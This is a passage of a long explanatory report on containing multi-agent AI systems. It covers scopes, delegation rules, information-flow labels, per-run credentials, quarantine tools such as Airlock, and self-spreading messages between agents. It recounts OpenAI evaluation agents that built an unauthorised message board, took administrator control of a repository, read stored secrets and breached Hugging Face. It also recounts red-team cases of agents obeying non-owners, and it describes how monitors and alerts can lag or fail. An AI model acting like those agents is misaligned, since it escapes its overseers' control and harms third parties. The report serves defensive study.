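Agents with coding tasks also spread the messages less, mainly because they focused on their project files and forgot to pass them on. Agents without a task or a defined character were the easiest to infect. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious of what they read.

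A task may protect an agent from irrelevant messages and make it more receptive to relevant ones. The experimental messages had little to do with programming, so a coding task drew attention away from them. Agents on the July board also had demanding tasks and still joined in, but the messages there offered help with the problem the reader was trying to solve.

Susceptibility also depended on both the model and the kind of message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action messages even when the researchers put them in its system prompt. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI-dominance message in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator can't assume that a model which rejects one kind of message will reject another.

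The chain also made it unusually easy for the messages to spread. Most agents had little to do except talk to their assigned partner, and they could rewrite part of their own system prompt. The researchers had developed the messages mainly on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were relatively susceptible. In a local copy they built of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same search produced no message that spread successfully. A version that worked moderately well relied partly on a conventional malicious program. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

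## How the limits of a task can be defined and enforced

An operator cannot reliably predict which messages an agent will believe or obey, but can limit what the agent can do in response. Suppose A2 reads B1's line about getting supplier 12 replaced and decides to help. A2 would still need access to the audit files to build a case, and a way to contact the supplier to act on it. The company's written rules prohibit A2 from opening those files, but software can enforce the rules only after somebody has turned them into a scope.

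### From a rule to a scope

The table lists six things a scope can cover. For each, it gives a possible limit for A2's run on the sales report and a way software could check it.

| Part of the scope | Entry for A2's run | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| action | read, create and edit files | compare with the type of request |
| target | `sales-records` (read only) and `sales-report` | compare with the file's location |
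| purpose | write this quarter's report | indirect only |
| duration | two days | refuse requests after the deadline |
| onward sharing | drafts to A1, finished report to the finance manager | compare with the recipient |
| right to delegate | none | refuse requests to start another agent |

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for limiting the damage when one agent in a group goes wrong. Each permission in the system pairs a type of action, such as writing a file or sending a command to a device, with an explicit target. Deadlines and quotas limit how long a task can run and how much it can use. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates that list an agent's permitted tools, files and commands. Software loads the certificate alongside the agent.

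The right to delegate can also vary in extent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without constraints, from depth-bounded delegation, in which authority can be passed down only a fixed number of steps.

Purpose is the hardest part of a scope to check. When A2 requests the March orders, the storage system cannot determine whether A2 will use them to calculate a total or to find out which customers spend the most. A scope therefore cannot fully capture what makes a use authorised, but the company can rely less on purpose by narrowing the other parts. If A2 receives monthly totals instead of individual orders, it has much less data to misuse. The company should still write the purpose down so that a manager can judge requests for more access against it.

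Even the narrowest practical scope will allow some misuse, such as an agent rewriting a chapter when it was asked only to correct the spelling. Somebody has to review the result to notice this.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two principles for limiting access in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under least privilege, every program and user has only the access it needs for its job. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object.

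Neither OpenAI's package repository nor the invented company's workspace followed the principle of least privilege. To follow it, an operator has to know what a task requires, but does not have to foresee every way that agents might misuse spare access. OpenAI could have made the repository read-only for agents that only installed software without anticipating that agents might use it as a message board.

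Least privilege achieves little if agents can bypass access checks. A check placed where Destefanis and Aste logged file reads would have missed shell commands, and the memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested did not check one type of request.

EdgeCitadel, the runtime beneath Airlock, separates the agents on every machine from everything else with a privileged program. Agents hold no credentials for devices or the messaging system, so they have to send their requests through this program, which checks each one against the agent's scope. If a request would affect a registered outside device or service, the program checks again just before the action takes effect, in case someone has withdrawn permission.

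*EdgeCitadel* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026), a conference poster, describes an earlier version that included an observer, which stored a copy of all traffic. In a test, the observer captured all 50 messages. Messages between agents did not pass through it, however, so the agents could carry on even if it crashed. A record like this is useful to an investigator but cannot stop agents from collaborating without authorisation.

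Checking every request takes time. Zhan and colleagues measured a delay of 165 to 836 milliseconds for each small handoff between agents, compared with 7 to 50 milliseconds under A2A, Google's protocol for connecting agents. The effect on whole workflows was much smaller, because the work itself took longer than the handoffs. Across seven workflows, total times ranged from 8.5% shorter than A2A's to 8.5% longer.

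These tests do not show how well EdgeCitadel would withstand agents like those at OpenAI. EdgeCitadel controls only the routes that pass through it, and Zhan and colleagues assume that agents do not try to evade or attack the enforcement software. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the repository that connected them.

### The delegation rule

When one agent starts another, the system has to decide what the new agent may do. EdgeCitadel calls the first agent's task the parent and the new task the child. It applies this rule:

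Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child's agent) ∩ Scope(parent)

An agent's grant is the standing list of permissions that an administrator has given it. A child agent's scope may include only permissions that are in its grant and that its parent agent has also given it.

Suppose agent A1 starts agent A2 to write the sales report. A1 may read sales, write reports and email finance. A2's standing grant lets it read sales, write reports and read invoices.

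| Permission | In A1's scope? | In A2's grant? | May A2 have it for this task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| read sales | yes | yes | yes |
| write reports | yes | yes | yes |
| email finance | yes | no | no |
| read invoices | no | yes | no |

A2 may at most read sales and write reports. It cannot email finance, because the administrator never gave it that permission and A1 cannot add it. It also cannot read invoices, even though it is allowed to on other tasks, because A1 lacks that permission and so cannot pass it on. A1 could limit A2 further, for example by letting it write only one draft.

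The same rule applies if A2 starts another agent, so the new agent can't have more authority than A2. This also solves part of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. If A2 formally delegates the reading of invoices to B1, the new task inherits A2's limits and the system blocks it. But if A2 only leaves B1 a note asking for a summary, the system has no record of a delegation and doesn't apply A2's limits. Least privilege would help here, because B1 doesn't need write access to `sales-report` and, without it, could not deliver the summary there.

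A scope does not limit how many agents a chain can contain. The EdgeCitadel poster separately limits a chain to five steps and each agent to five unanswered requests. It also checks for repeated text, which might be a sign that two agents are passing the same job back and forth.

The rule can also conflict with least privilege. A parent must hold every permission it passes on, so an agent that coordinates a varied project needs all the permissions of the agents beneath it. If that coordinator fails or starts following bad instructions, it can do more damage than any one of those agents could. The company can avoid this by having the finance manager start A1 and B1 separately, so that no agent holds permissions for both tasks.

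To apply the rule, software also has to recognise when one permission is narrower than another. This is easy for folders, since everything in `sales-report/drafts` is also in `sales-report`. It is harder to say whether "summarise the orders" is narrower than "read the orders". *Overlaying Governance* leaves each field of use to define the general ordering of such permissions.

EdgeCitadel detected agents' attempts to start work outside the permitted scope in all 50 test runs, typically within about 0.14 seconds. The researchers had programmed the agents to make these attempts, so the result mainly shows that the check responds quickly to a clear breach.

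### Why permission to read is not enough

B1 has to read suppliers' invoices to audit them. Suppose one lists a new price, effective from March. B1 may read this, but should not treat it as proof that the company agreed to the price. If B1 does treat it as proof and clears the invoice, it is still within its scope, which permits reading files in `invoices` and writing files in `audit`.

Permissions can also combine to allow something nobody wanted. A1 is allowed to read sales records and to email finance, so it can email customers' home addresses to finance. The delegation rule would not prevent this, because A1 is authorised to take each action.

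*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate that only allows or refuses an agent's request to use a resource. Information-flow control instead labels data and updates the labels as the data moves, so the system can base later decisions on where the data came from and who may see it.

### How labels work

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses confidentiality labels to record who may read data and integrity labels to record whether the data came from a trusted source.

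When an agent combines data, the system also combines the labels. Suppose A1, A2 and the finance manager may read the sales figures, and the company lets A2, B2 and the finance manager read a confirmed audit finding. If A2 writes a paragraph using both, only A2 and the finance manager may read it, because only they are on both lists. The integrity label marks the result as untrusted if any source is untrusted.

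Language models make this difficult because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context influenced an answer. The basic form of FIDES treats every part of the context as an influence and gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. Costa and colleagues mention more permissive methods, including one that tries to identify the messages that influenced the answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone.

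FIDES checks the labels before it carries out a tool request. An operator can require that an agent take consequential actions only on the basis of trusted information. This rule would stop B1 from approving a payment after it reads an invoice from outside the company. An operator can also require that an agent send data only to people who may read it. This would stop A1 from emailing customers' addresses to finance if finance was not on the list of those allowed to read them. FIDES makes these checks without relying on the model, so an attacker cannot bypass them by manipulating the model.

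The first rule alone would block a lot of ordinary work, since many tasks involve reading something from outside. FIDES therefore hides outside data from the main model. For example, it stores an email under a name like "email 1", and the main model can call a tool to forward "email 1" without reading it. If the main model needs information from the email, a separate model with no tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

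A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for hidden instructions or stolen data, so an operator may decide to let an agent act on it. But the format doesn't limit how much harm one wrong answer can do. If B1 asks whether an invoice matches the agreed price, a false "yes" may be enough to release the payment.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also tags individual values with their origin and permitted use, and checks these tags when the agent calls a tool. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both separate the planning model from untrusted text in a way Willison proposed in 2023. FIDES hides data only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive.

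Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policy enforcement, it did 6.3% worse than the basic design because of its extra complexity. The models are old, but the protection comes from the program around them, so it should depend less on the model than the completion rates do.

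FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but it does not prevent someone from inferring information by watching what an agent does. If A2 contacts the legal department only when a supplier is in dispute, anyone who sees the contact and knows this pattern can infer the dispute. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter standard that would cover this, but it would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public after it had read a secret.

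### Labels on information that agents store

The AgentDojo tests concern text from outside. When agents share files, the operator also has to decide how to label what they write for one another. Ding and colleagues suggest recording who may use each piece of stored information and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. The system could then treat B1's note of a 4% overcharge as evidence and refuse to treat its request to drop supplier 12 as policy.

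The label has to stay with the information in storage. If B1 reads an untrusted invoice and saves a note without a label, the next run that opens the note will appear to have a clean context. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* therefore proposes labelling everything that agents save to memory or retrieve from it. *SPA* (2026) applies flow control to agents that keep information from one request to the next.

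*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, marks everything an agent retrieves from memory as data that the agent must not treat as instructions. The mark alone cannot guarantee this, because the model still reads the text and may follow instructions in it. To enforce the rule, the system has to check what the agent then does, as FIDES does.

### When labels block useful work

Once an agent has read something labelled sensitive, everything it writes may be labelled sensitive too, and so may everything that other agents write after reading its work. Security researchers call this label creep. A serious objection to strict labelling is that label creep will eventually block so much ordinary work that operators switch the system off.

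Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem without language models. In most of their experiments, a group of agents shared 20 tool calls, many of which depended on the results of others. Some calls introduced sensitive data. Any agent that received the data kept the sensitive label, even if it only passed the data on. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or took place under a sensitive label. This share only approximates lost work, since a real policy would not block all of those calls.

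How the agents were connected made some difference. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points compared with the best layout for the same tasks, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three. Connecting all the agents directly to each other matched the best layout, because no agent had to carry data it did not need.

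Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread of labels, as did giving the sensitive calls to a few particular agents. But adding agents can create many more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, while 20 have 190. Labels spread even with the best layout, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need a way to remove them.

The simulated agents all belonged to one task, so the result isn't a reason to connect tasks that should stay separate. The company could connect A1 directly to A2, and B1 directly to B2, without connecting the two pairs to each other.

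Zhan and colleagues saw a similar problem with real agents. Three coding agents revised a document together, using a board where they could add entries but not change them. On three occasions, a slow copy of the document store gave one agent an outdated version. By the end, the system had marked 11 of the board's 22 entries as tainted, or dependent on faulty material. It marked an entry if the agent that wrote it had been exposed to the outdated text, whether or not the text had affected the entry. The marks also did not clear automatically when an agent read faulty text to repair it.

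Removing a label is called declassification. For example, the finance manager might read the audit findings and approve a single sentence for the sales report. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* would require a record of every such decision. A program could approve simple cases, but the approved information may reveal more than it seems to. For instance, a total might identify the only supplier that sent bills that month.

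Operators can also stop labels from spreading. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design in which a main agent gives untrusted material to a subagent. The subagent can still use tools, but faces restrictions after it has read the material. The main agent's context stays clean unless that agent looks at the result. The company could do the same by starting a short, separate run to examine a suspicious invoice.

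Neelou and colleagues object that designs like CaMeL add delays, use more tokens and require developers to restructure their applications. These drawbacks matter, although Neelou and colleagues are promoting a rival framework. Their framework relies partly on security instructions in the model's context, and they acknowledge that such defences depend on the model's reasoning. That may be good enough for a typing error in a draft, but a check outside the model is easier to justify for payments or customers' private data.

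### A separate identity for each run

Scopes and labels are useful only if the system can identify which run is making a request. If all of A1's runs share one password, the system cannot give them different permissions, keep two of them separate when the company wants independent totals, or identify afterwards which one wrote a faulty figure.

*Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, gives each run its own credential and its own list of resources and permitted operations. The agent sends this credential with each action it requests on a device. EdgeCitadel also creates a separate credential for each attempt at a task. An operator can then withdraw one credential without interrupting other runs of the same agent.

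A credential should also expire soon after the work is due to finish. If A2 leaves a password in a log and B2 finds it the next day, the password will no longer work. Short lifetimes can interrupt tasks that take longer than expected, so the system needs a way to renew credentials. Whoever approves a renewal should check that the task is still active, because automatic renewal would let access continue indefinitely.

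Each artefact should have separate read and write permissions where practical. In *Nexus*, an agent may be allowed to read a workspace but not write to it. The company could let A2 read A1's figures but not change them, and let all four agents read the table of product codes but allow only an employee to edit it. These limits would protect B1's list of discrepancies from A2's unrequested repairs.

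Reading can also leave traces that other agents can see. The agent that started the July board had seen other agents' package requests in the shared cache. If agents must be isolated from each other, even a read-only service has to hide each run's requests from other runs. Otherwise, agents could send messages through a sequence of requests.

### What happens when agents can edit the record of ownership

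All these controls depend on a reliable record of who is in charge. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents that kept much of this information in files the agents could edit. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents had email accounts, persistent storage and command-line access, and people could talk to them on the chat service Discord.

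Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Anyone else who talked to it was a non-owner. The agent's operating instructions, identity, user profile and memory were in text files that the software loaded into its context on every turn. The agent could change any of these files during a conversation, so anyone who persuaded it to do so could change what it would later read about whom it served and how it should behave.

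In one case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to Chris, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting the whole email account. It asked Natalie to confirm, then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

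Natalie did not need to change the ownership files to do this. Ash asked for permission, but from Natalie instead of Chris, and nothing outside the model checked whether she had authority over Chris's account. If the system had required Chris's credential for the reset, her approval would have had no effect.

Shapira and colleagues also report that agents obeyed other people who did not own them, that people could impersonate someone with authority, and that part of a system was taken over. They tested whether these failures could happen, so their results do not show how common such failures are. They gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and did not follow the software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. A company could still make the same mistakes if it treated a personal assistant as a shared service.

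An agent may need to know who its owner is, but it does not need to change the official record of owners and permissions. The operator can let agents read that record but allow only an administrator to edit it. An agent could still misunderstand the record or believe an impostor, but the system would check its actions against the official version. The files an agent can edit should contain only its own notes, and the system should not load them as if they were the operator's instructions. In the mind-virus experiment, messages spread much better from an editable file that the software loaded into the system prompt than from other files.

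### A channel that agents may use

Agents still need a way to share work and ask for help if an operator closes unauthorised channels. *AgentKernel* keeps memory private by default. To share it, someone has to name the agents that may read it, put it in a task's workspace, or get a person to approve its release. The system never shares highly sensitive memory automatically, and it records each agent's access to shared entries.

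A channel for the sales report could follow the same approach:

| Feature | Setting for the sales report |
|---|---|
| participants | this quarter's runs of A1 and A2, and the finance manager |
| purpose | sharing figures, drafts and questions for the report |
| entries | agents can add entries but not change old ones, and each shows which run wrote it |
| reads | the system records which run opened which version |
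| missing file | the agent asks the finance manager and explains why it needs the file |
| impossible task | the agent reports the problem, and the run can end there |

If the company records reads as well as writes, it can see who may have relied on a mistake. The records also show whether the channel is still being used for its intended purpose. If A1 and A2 start using it to discuss supplier disputes, the manager can see this and decide whether to allow it.

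The company should ensure that requests for missing files reach someone with authority to answer them. In the company's channel, a request like the one for the protein database file would go to the finance manager, who could supply the file, refuse or change the task. The agent must treat silence as a refusal, since one of OpenAI's agents took 40 seconds of silence as permission for a risky step. If the manager may take a day to answer, the agent should be able to save its progress and stop.

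An agent that reports that a task is impossible must score at least as well as one that keeps looking for a way round the rules. If a test gives no credit for an accurate report, or training rewards only finished work, the agent has a reason to keep looking. This matters because OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks discussed on the July board. Rewarding every report, however, might lead agents to give up on difficult work. To credit only correct reports, the operator could check some of them or include tasks whose answers are already known.

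It is unclear how many agents would use a permitted channel instead of making their own. If OpenAI is right that collaboration training taught its agents to look for one another, a permitted channel may reduce the need for unauthorised ones without stopping agents from looking for each other. The operator therefore still has to limit where each run can write.

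## Stopping the spread without stopping all work

Limits on where agents can write will sometimes fail, and someone then has to decide whether to stop the agents. OpenAI had four warnings about its agents between late May and 19 July 2026, and let work continue after the first three. In at least one of those three cases, staff had found the message board and decided that the agents could continue.

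### OpenAI's four warnings

In late May, the OpenAI team that saw an agent using the message board on Artifactory, the company's package repository, also noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told, and the activity continued.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which connections other machines will accept. Responders traced it to an evaluation on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks, and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, but responders do not seem to have discovered this until 5 July. In the meantime, the agents installed their own software there and kept sharing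 credentials and results.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the events of May and June among the signs the company missed or failed to act on. The responders on 27 June had identified both the evaluation and the channel, so they did not miss the sign. OpenAI has not explained the advice they gave. They may have thought a port sweep was normal in a test of hacking ability.

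On 5 July, the day after Artifactory went down, another alert led responders to an unauthorised user account and the software the agents had installed. The responders treated the problem as a break-in and repaired the repository before evaluations resumed. Those in charge were still unaware of the board or its importance, although other responders had found it eight days earlier. After the repairs, the agents were as ready to communicate as before, and they soon built the July board.

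The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's identities. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and had taken control of an underlying machine. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face only the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened.

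### A new rule for doubtful cases

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts by default, unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Under this rule, responders would have had to pause the activity on 27 June, even knowing that it came from an evaluation, because the activity was real. On 19 July, a page at 12:03 would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

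Both examples assume that OpenAI would have put the alert in its most severe category, which includes violations of a critical security boundary. The company is still writing its escalation criteria and plans for them to cover unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. It also plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

Thirty minutes is a long time for these agents. On 11 July, they took only 26 minutes to get from first seeing a Hugging Face server's internal settings to posting its credentials on the board. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for a monitor's finding to reach staff, so a pause could come an hour after the monitor first detects something. The company is developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

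Stopping the spread without stopping all work depends heavily on reasoning monitors, which are language models that read another model's private reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used these monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the July evaluations. It claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

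This is plausible, because the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so it tested them on the kind of behaviour it had tuned them to find. It gives no figure for false alarms, which could be common when the task itself is hacking. Harm could also have happened before the page. Agents broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, on the morning of 9 July, and OpenAI's claim would hold even if the page had come 20 hours after the break-in.

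Responders would then have had to decide whether the alert was real. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) questions the reliance on AI monitors because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, found that AI analysis of the logs was often wrong or missing key details. The investigators were asking AI systems to explain a long, tangled series of events, which is harder than noticing that one agent is attacking a server. Greenblatt's finding is a stronger reason to doubt that responders could use AI to settle a difficult case in 30 minutes than to doubt that AI monitors could notice an attack.

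If responders must pause whenever they are unsure, they will sometimes pause harmless work. The rule is easier to follow if a pause affects only the runs that the problem may have reached.

### Four responses to a fault

Suppose the invented company learns at 09:30 that A1 has written wrong figures into a sales file. It has four options:

- It can stop the source, by pausing A1 or blocking the file. This does nothing about agents that have already read it.
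- It can stop the team, by pausing A1 and A2. This fails if the figures have already reached B1 or B2.
- It can block all outside actions, such as emails and payments, for all four agents. The wrong figures then cannot leave the company, but neither can the results of work that never used them.
- It can stop only what depends on the file, if it knows which runs those are.

Zhan and colleagues compared such responses on their EdgeCitadel runtime in seven test workflows with seven agents each. Simple programs that followed fixed plans stood in for the agents, so the researchers knew exactly which outputs a fault had affected. They marked some outside actions as protected, which meant that nothing based on the fault should trigger them. The last two rows of the table are versions of Airlock.

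| Response | Runs with no faulty protected action after the alert (of 54) | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| block the faulty agent's output | 3 | 100% |
| stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| stop every task later in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| pause whatever depends on the fault | 54 | 83% |
| take the cheapest steps that protect outside actions | 54 | 100% |

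"Healthy work" here means tasks that the fault had not affected but that a response might interrupt. The figure excludes anything an agent had to do twice. Stopping every later task preserved the smallest amount of healthy work because a plan lists tasks that might depend on the source, whether or not they used the faulty output.

The controls that come with existing software have the same problem. With Google's A2A protocol, cancelling the faulty agent's tasks prevented later faulty actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 but kept none of the healthy work. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can return a whole workflow to a saved state and run it again. This worked in all 18 runs tested, but it kept only 16% of the work and repeated some outside actions, which for a company could mean paying a supplier's invoice twice.

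### Tracing what the fault has reached

To stop only the work that depends on a fault, an operator needs a record of which run wrote each artefact and which runs later read it (its provenance). In Airlock, a program on each machine records the messages, reads, writes and outside actions that pass through it. A central coordinator combines these records into a graph, with an arrow from each piece of information to whatever used it. The graph also connects successive runs that share a conversation or memory. If a run doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock counts everything it received as used.

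When an alert names a faulty artefact, Airlock marks it as tainted and follows the arrows forward. It takes account of time. If v used u, the taint passes from u to v only when

t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

In words, u must already have been tainted when v used it. The table applies this rule to a morning at the invented company.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A1 writes a faulty sales file | the file is the origin of the taint |
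| 09:02 | B2 reads A2's notes | none |
| 09:05 | A2 reads the faulty file | A2 becomes tainted |
| 09:10 | A2 writes a draft | the draft is tainted |
| 09:20 | B1 reads the draft | B1 becomes tainted |
| 09:30 | an alert names the sales file | Airlock traces the taint |

A2 is tainted because it read the faulty file, and B1 is tainted because it read a draft that A2 wrote afterwards. B2 also used A2's work, but it read A2's notes at 09:02, before A2 read the faulty file at 09:05, so those notes could not have contained the faulty figures.

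A search that ignored the times would go from the file to A2 and then to B2, and the company would stop B2 for no reason. B2 stays clean unless it opens tainted material, such as a list that B1 wrote after 09:20.

A1 is not tainted, because the alert was for its file and not the run. The company may want to pause A1 anyway, because it might make the same mistake again. If A1 had triggered the alert by exceeding its permissions, Airlock would have started the trace from A1.

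The company's rules forbid both pairs of agents from reading each other's files. The trace still has to include those reads, because an unauthorised reader can spread a wrong figure as easily as an authorised one.

### Pausing runs or blocking their outside actions

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses every tainted run, revokes the run's permission to act outside the system, and holds the artefacts and pending actions that depend on the fault.

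Suppose that A2 can send the report to the finance manager and B1 can approve payments to suppliers. Suppose also that the company loses 3 units of work for each run it pauses and 1 for each outside action it revokes. Full quarantine pauses A2 and B1, which loses 6 units. It also revokes their outside actions, but this adds no loss while the pause lasts, because a paused run can't take any.

The company could instead let both runs continue and revoke only the two outside actions, at a cost of 2. Neither the report nor a payment based on the wrong figures could then leave the company.

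Airlock's other option finds such solutions with a minimum-cost cut, which is the lowest-cost set of measures that leaves no path from a tainted run to a protected action. That set can include pauses as well as revocations. For example, if B1 had four outside actions, revoking them all would cost 4, whereas pausing B1 would cost 3. The lowest-cost response would then be to pause B1 and revoke A2's one action, for a total of 4.

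A cheap measure is useless if it takes effect too late. Airlock therefore counts a measure against an action only if

time now + planning allowance + time for the order to arrive < earliest time of the action

By default, the planning allowance is 0.05 seconds and the arrival time is 0.4 seconds. Suppose B1 again has one outside action and may approve a payment two seconds after the alert. If an order to revoke that permission takes four seconds to reach the payment system, the planning allowance brings the total to 4.05 seconds, which is too late. An order to pause B1 might arrive in 0.4 seconds, for a total of 0.45 seconds, which is early enough. Airlock would therefore pause B1 and revoke A2's action, at a cost of 4 instead of 2.

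Zhan and colleagues tested how much deadlines matter by adding delays of up to four seconds. With the longest delay, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through. This is only weak evidence that deadlines matter.

Agents keep working while these orders travel, and real delays can exceed the estimates. At the busiest machine, the slowest 1% of orders took at least about 2.3 seconds. When there may not be time for a precise cut, Airlock first applies a wider set of temporary holds. Once every affected machine has confirmed its orders and the coordinator has caught up with those machines' records, Airlock releases the holds that the precise cut does not need. Zhan and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions are correct, no tainted run can take a protected action after this confirmation. In the main tests,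 confirmation came a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert.

The figures for lost work in the example are invented, but Airlock's own figures are also only estimates. They correlated poorly with the computing work that runs lost (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). A different method of estimating raised the correlation to 0.7 when the researchers checked it afterwards. A bad estimate may cause Airlock to stop more healthy work than necessary, but the safety proof does not depend on the estimates.

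Finding the measures that stop the spread with the least disruption to work can be very hard, particularly when one measure affects several runs at once. The search is quick if each measure affects only one run and the stronger measures include the weaker ones. This is another reason to give each run its own credential.

### What the cheaper response leaves behind

If the company only revokes outside actions, A2 and B1 keep working with wrong figures, and any run that reads their output becomes tainted. If B2 opened B1's list at 09:40, Airlock would have to revoke B2's outside action too, raising the total to 3. Full quarantine would have kept the list from B2.

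Zhan and colleagues measured this difference in a test with a household assistant. A planning agent gave the assistant a schedule with a wrong entry, which entered its memory. The assistant then answered users' questions and sometimes switched a desk lamp. A separate agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. Only commands to devices were protected. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. The table gives averages over five runs for each response to the alert.

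| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Tainted answers | Commands from the separate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| block the schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| minimum-cost cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

The minimum-cost cut prevented every faulty lamp command but let almost all the tainted answers through, because the researchers had left answers to users unprotected. When they gave tainted answers no value in a simulation of an early alert, the cut blocked the schedule before the assistant read it in all 120 runs. When they counted those answers as useful work, the assistant gave 13,556 wrong ones. An operator that uses the minimum-cost cut therefore has to decide whether a wrong answer is a harm to prevent.

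Stopping the team did as well as full quarantine in this test, because the fault had not spread beyond the team. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule did better than either version of Airlock. Blocking kept all 45 answers correct in each of its five runs, whereas each version of Airlock acted in time in only one of five runs. An operator who catches a fault this early should block its source first and trace the fault afterwards.

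### A test with real lamps and language models

The assistant test also used simple programs instead of language models. For a more realistic trial, Zhan and colleagues had language-model agents use a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby. The agents controlled physical lamps and posted announcements. In most runs, the researchers corrupted one booking as an agent read it. They scored 161 runs with six combinations of models, including Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5.

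Every model that read the wrong booking acted on it. In 20 runs without containment, covering every model except Qwen, agents issued 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either version of Airlock, they issued none on any model. The researchers compared the lamps' own history with Airlock's records. All 1,870 changes matched a command that Airlock had allowed, and none of the 704 commands it held back had reached a lamp.

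When the corrupted booking reached the planner in charge of all the rooms, full quarantine left the building's assistant unable to answer any of the six questions it was asked. With the minimum-cost cut, it answered five correctly and failed only on the one about the affected room.

Across 48 matched pairs of runs in the seven workflows, the cut kept an average of only 4.3 percentage points more healthy work than full quarantine, which could be chance. That difference is smaller than the gap between the two versions' medians of 83% and 100%. The cut did much better when faulty runs kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. In ten such runs, it kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%. But in 1,860 paired simulations of spreading faults, the cut kept slightly less healthy work than full quarantine.

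Full quarantine therefore seems the better default for work like the company's. It needs fewer orders, and it stops agents from adding to drafts that someone will have to correct later. The cut is more useful for a service that people rely on continuously, provided its tainted answers do little harm.

### When the alert names the wrong origin

In most of these tests, the researchers gave Airlock the exact origin of the fault, but a real alert may identify only a symptom. If the company's alert flagged B1's list and Airlock treated the list as the origin, it would trace forward from there and leave A2 free to send the faulty report to the finance manager.

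Airlock can also trace back from a symptom to everything it depended on. In simulations, the true origin came first in the list of suspects 37% of the time and in the top three 97% of the time. In 36 runs on real machines, Airlock always put the symptom first and the true origin second. Containing only the first suspect was enough in 27 of these runs but failed in all nine where a faulty plan had also reached other branches of the work.

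The company could be more cautious and start from every suspect, which in the example means treating B1, A2, the draft and the sales file as possible origins. This would catch the report, but it would also stop more healthy work when the graph has many branches. OpenAI's alert of 19 July was a symptom of this kind. The unusual requests pointed to Artifactory, but the activity behind them had also reached Hugging Face and Modal.

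### A message board that nobody recorded

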